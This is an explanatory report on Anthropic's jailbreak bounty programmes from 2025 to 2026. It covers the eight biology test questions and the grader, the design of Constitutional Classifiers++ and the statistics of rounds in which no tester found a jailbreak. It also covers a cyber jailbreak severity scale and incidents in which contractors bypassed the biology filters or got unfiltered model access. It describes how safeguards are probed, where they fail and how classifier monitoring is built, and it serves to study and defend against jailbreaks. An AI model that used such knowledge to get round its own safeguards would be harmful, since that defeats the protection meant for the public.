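On 22 May 2025, the day Opus 4 launched, Anthropic moved its bounty testers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the new model. They could now attack the filters on the model the filters were meant to protect, which the bounty had not allowed before. Anthropic kept applications open and said that participants might test other safety systems later. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found in public, so people could contribute without being able to create a jailbreak themselves.

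### How the continuing programme works

Anthropic described the rules in its first risk report, published in February 2026. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a version of the model that lets Anthropic monitor their attempts. They may use it only to try to get answers to eight harmful questions about biology. An automatic grader checks whether an answer is informative enough to count.

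The eight set questions make testers' results easy to compare. But a tester can tune a jailbreak to those questions, and it may then fail on others. All eight are about biology, so the programme does not test how well the filters handle chemical weapons, which Anthropic puts in the same risk category.

Anthropic can also train on the testers' attempts, which makes old attacks a poor test of new filters.

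The February report puts the top reward for each new universal jailbreak at $45,000, up from $25,000 in May 2025. Anthropic also pays smaller sums for jailbreaks that are not universal, which it says helps keep testers involved. The 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticised AI companies' bounties as too narrow puts the maximum at $35,000. The post is later than the report, so Anthropic may have cut the reward, or the post may be wrong. Anthropic roughly estimates that a jailbreak takes fifty hours, so a successful tester would earn $900 an hour at the higher figure and $700 at the lower.

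Participation looks healthy. The programme averaged more than 100 active testers a month from May 2025 to February 2026, compared with 183 in total over the two months of the 2024 bounty.

Anthropic also continued to run short, dedicated contests like the one in May 2025. It has changed its classifiers repeatedly since then to make them more robust and to cut costs, and it generally runs a dedicated bounty on the new version before deploying a significant change.

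The programme now matters more than Anthropic planned. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic also expected its monitoring classifiers to help it spot new jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this monitoring because the results were not "actionable enough". It still pays outside firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks on sale, but they had found no universal ones. Anthropic admits this might only mean that the firms had failed to get into the places where people trade them.

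### Private jailbreaks and slow fixes

As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak of its new filters. By that measure, the filters had done better than Anthropic forecast in 2025.

However, bounty testers and other outside red-teamers had privately found jailbreaks, which Anthropic said "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent. Anthropic did not say how many jailbreaks there were or how long the fixes took, so outsiders cannot compare the delays with its 2025 estimate of one to ten days for adjusting the classifiers.

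Some delay comes from prioritisation. When Anthropic decides how to respond to a jailbreak and how fast, it considers whether the jailbreak is public, how good it is, what a fix would require and how much the fix would annoy legitimate users. A jailbreak known only to Anthropic and one tester under a non-disclosure agreement can reasonably wait longer than one on social media.

How long Anthropic can safely wait to fix a weakness depends on how likely someone else is to find it. Anthropic says that many of the jailbreaks it has seen exploit overlapping weaknesses, and finds this reassuring because one change may fix several vulnerabilities, including some it does not know about. But overlap also means that different testers keep finding the same weaknesses. A malicious attacker might find them too, and a slow fix allows more time for that.

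Anthropic's other reassurance is that most of these jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse, "sometimes substantially". It bases this on limited testing.

Anthropic also learned of jailbreaks from outside the bounty. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government testers discovered universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve its defences. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's second risk report, from August 2026, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If so, a month with few bounty finds is weak evidence that the filters are sound, because a more capable team might have broken them in the same month.

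Anthropic hopes eventually to depend less on outsiders. One goal under its Responsible Scaling Policy is for its own red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic has tied this goal to a future stage when AI can automate much of AI research. According to thezvi, it had made only marginal progress towards this and related goals by August 2026.

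### What a round without a winner can show

Two published rounds ended without a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues reported one of them in their January 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers++. The new system evaluates Claude's answer together with the conversation that led to it, because earlier filters evaluated the output alone, which left gaps that attackers could use. To limit the added computation, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computation. Some of the classifiers also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This adds little computation because the model has to produce those numbers anyway.

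Testers spent about 1,700 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but it was not a universal jailbreak. No tester got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's.

The other round tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

It is easy to read too much into a zero. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then $e^{-1000r}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

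$$e^{-1000r} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{1000} \approx 0.003$$

That is about one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but the round's results are also consistent with a rate that high. For the 1,700 hours spent on Constitutional Classifiers++, the same calculation gives about one per 567 hours.

Serious contestants in the public challenge of February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours and produced one clear universal jailbreak. If Fable 5's safeguards were no better than the ones tested then, testers would still have had about a 76% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours. Anthropic would need roughly 11,000 hours of testing without a find to rule out the old rate. The Fable 5 result is consistent with anything from no improvement over the 2025 filters to a large one.

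Assuming a constant rate also favours the filters, because testers build a jailbreak over many hours and rarely succeed in the early ones. If a hundred people had shared the 1,000 hours equally, each would have spent ten, a fifth of what Anthropic thinks a skilled attacker needs. Twenty people working fifty hours each would have been a much harder test.

Real attackers have some disadvantages compared with testers and some advantages. They have no grader, and they risk losing their accounts after repeated attempts. But they can spend months on the problem or buy a method from someone else, and they don't need to answer Anthropic's eight questions. It is hard to say which of these differences matter more, and the number of hours spent testing doesn't settle it.

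A result like this also applies only to the version tested. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later retrained the model's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests. Anthropic consulted experts on which requests to block, and checked that the new version would still generally block harmful biology and research that could be misused. Scientists had good reason to want the change, but looser filters generally let more attacks through, so the new version needed its own test.

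### Jailbreaks for hacking

In June 2026 a claim circulated publicly that Fable 5 had been jailbroken, and Anthropic disputed it. The two sides in such a dispute can easily mean different things, because "jailbreak" refers both to a prompt that extracts one mildly forbidden answer and to a method that removes every safeguard. A claim to have found such a prompt would not contradict the result of a bounty round in which nobody found such a method.

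That summer, after putting Fable 5 back into service, Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed one for cybersecurity. It also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

The draft scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four things determine the score:

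- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

If a jailbreak gives no new capability, the scoring stops at zero. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum, which Anthropic can raise but not lower.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered it then, before any other tool could, would have scored high because it would have given an attacker something new. A model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it.

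Universality matters less here than in the biology bounty, because a hacker may need only one answer. Anthropic says it might raise the rating of a narrow, unreliable jailbreak if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

Good and bad uses are also harder to tell apart, because defenders need the same skill to find flaws in their own code that attackers use. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it set this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When the cyber classifiers flag something, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

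Anthropic also runs a software-security bounty, separate from its two jailbreak programmes, which it opened to the public in May 2026. It pays for flaws in the company's code and infrastructure, such as ways of getting round the permission prompts in its coding tool. Jailbreaks are excluded, and Anthropic asks people to send them to a separate email address. Anthropic discloses much more about the terms of the software bounty than about those of the jailbreak programmes. Under the published terms, only the first of several duplicate reports earns a reward, Anthropic aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company. Testers in the biology programme, by contrast, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

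### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it. This was the classifiers' largest known failure in this period, and it did not involve a jailbreak.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had run contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the model. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Nobody reviewed what the filters would have caught, because the only record was in the raw transcripts.

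No bounty could have found this, because testers attack a version of the model that Anthropic sets up with the filters running and have no reason to look at the contractor platforms. Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds to confirm that all three blocked the same things, but this check did not cover the contractor platforms. In the August report, Anthropic admitted that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

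This was serious by Anthropic's own standards. In February it had written that a period when its output filters were down and harmful questions got answers would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, "although worse". For the contractors, such a period lasted eleven months. They did not need to find a jailbreak, and their answers did not have the loss of quality that Anthropic says most jailbreaks cause.

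The group was also larger than the one Anthropic had deliberately exempted for commercial work. In February the largest such exemption covered up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company. Anthropic vetted these customers by hand but left the vetting of contractors to outside vendors. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about, and Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

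To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during those months. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations whose content could be used for good or harm.

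This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a weapon, but weaker evidence that nobody asked covertly. Anthropic says an attacker might get help by asking harmless-looking questions that add up to something dangerous, and a model searching for harmful content could easily miss those. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason assumes a novice needs help over weeks or months, which Anthropic has never been sure of.

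The same platforms had another breach in the spring of 2026. A few contractors used a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology filters that could block their requests. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes. Thezvi thought it unlikely that anyone had used the key for biological weapons, and worried more that somebody had copied the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He wrote that, after both episodes, if someone told him they had got round the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them entirely rather than used a jailbreak.

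Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed, and it revised its risk rating. In February it had rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it changed the rating for that period to "low". Neither label corresponds to a published probability, so the size of the change is unclear. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Anthropic published it.
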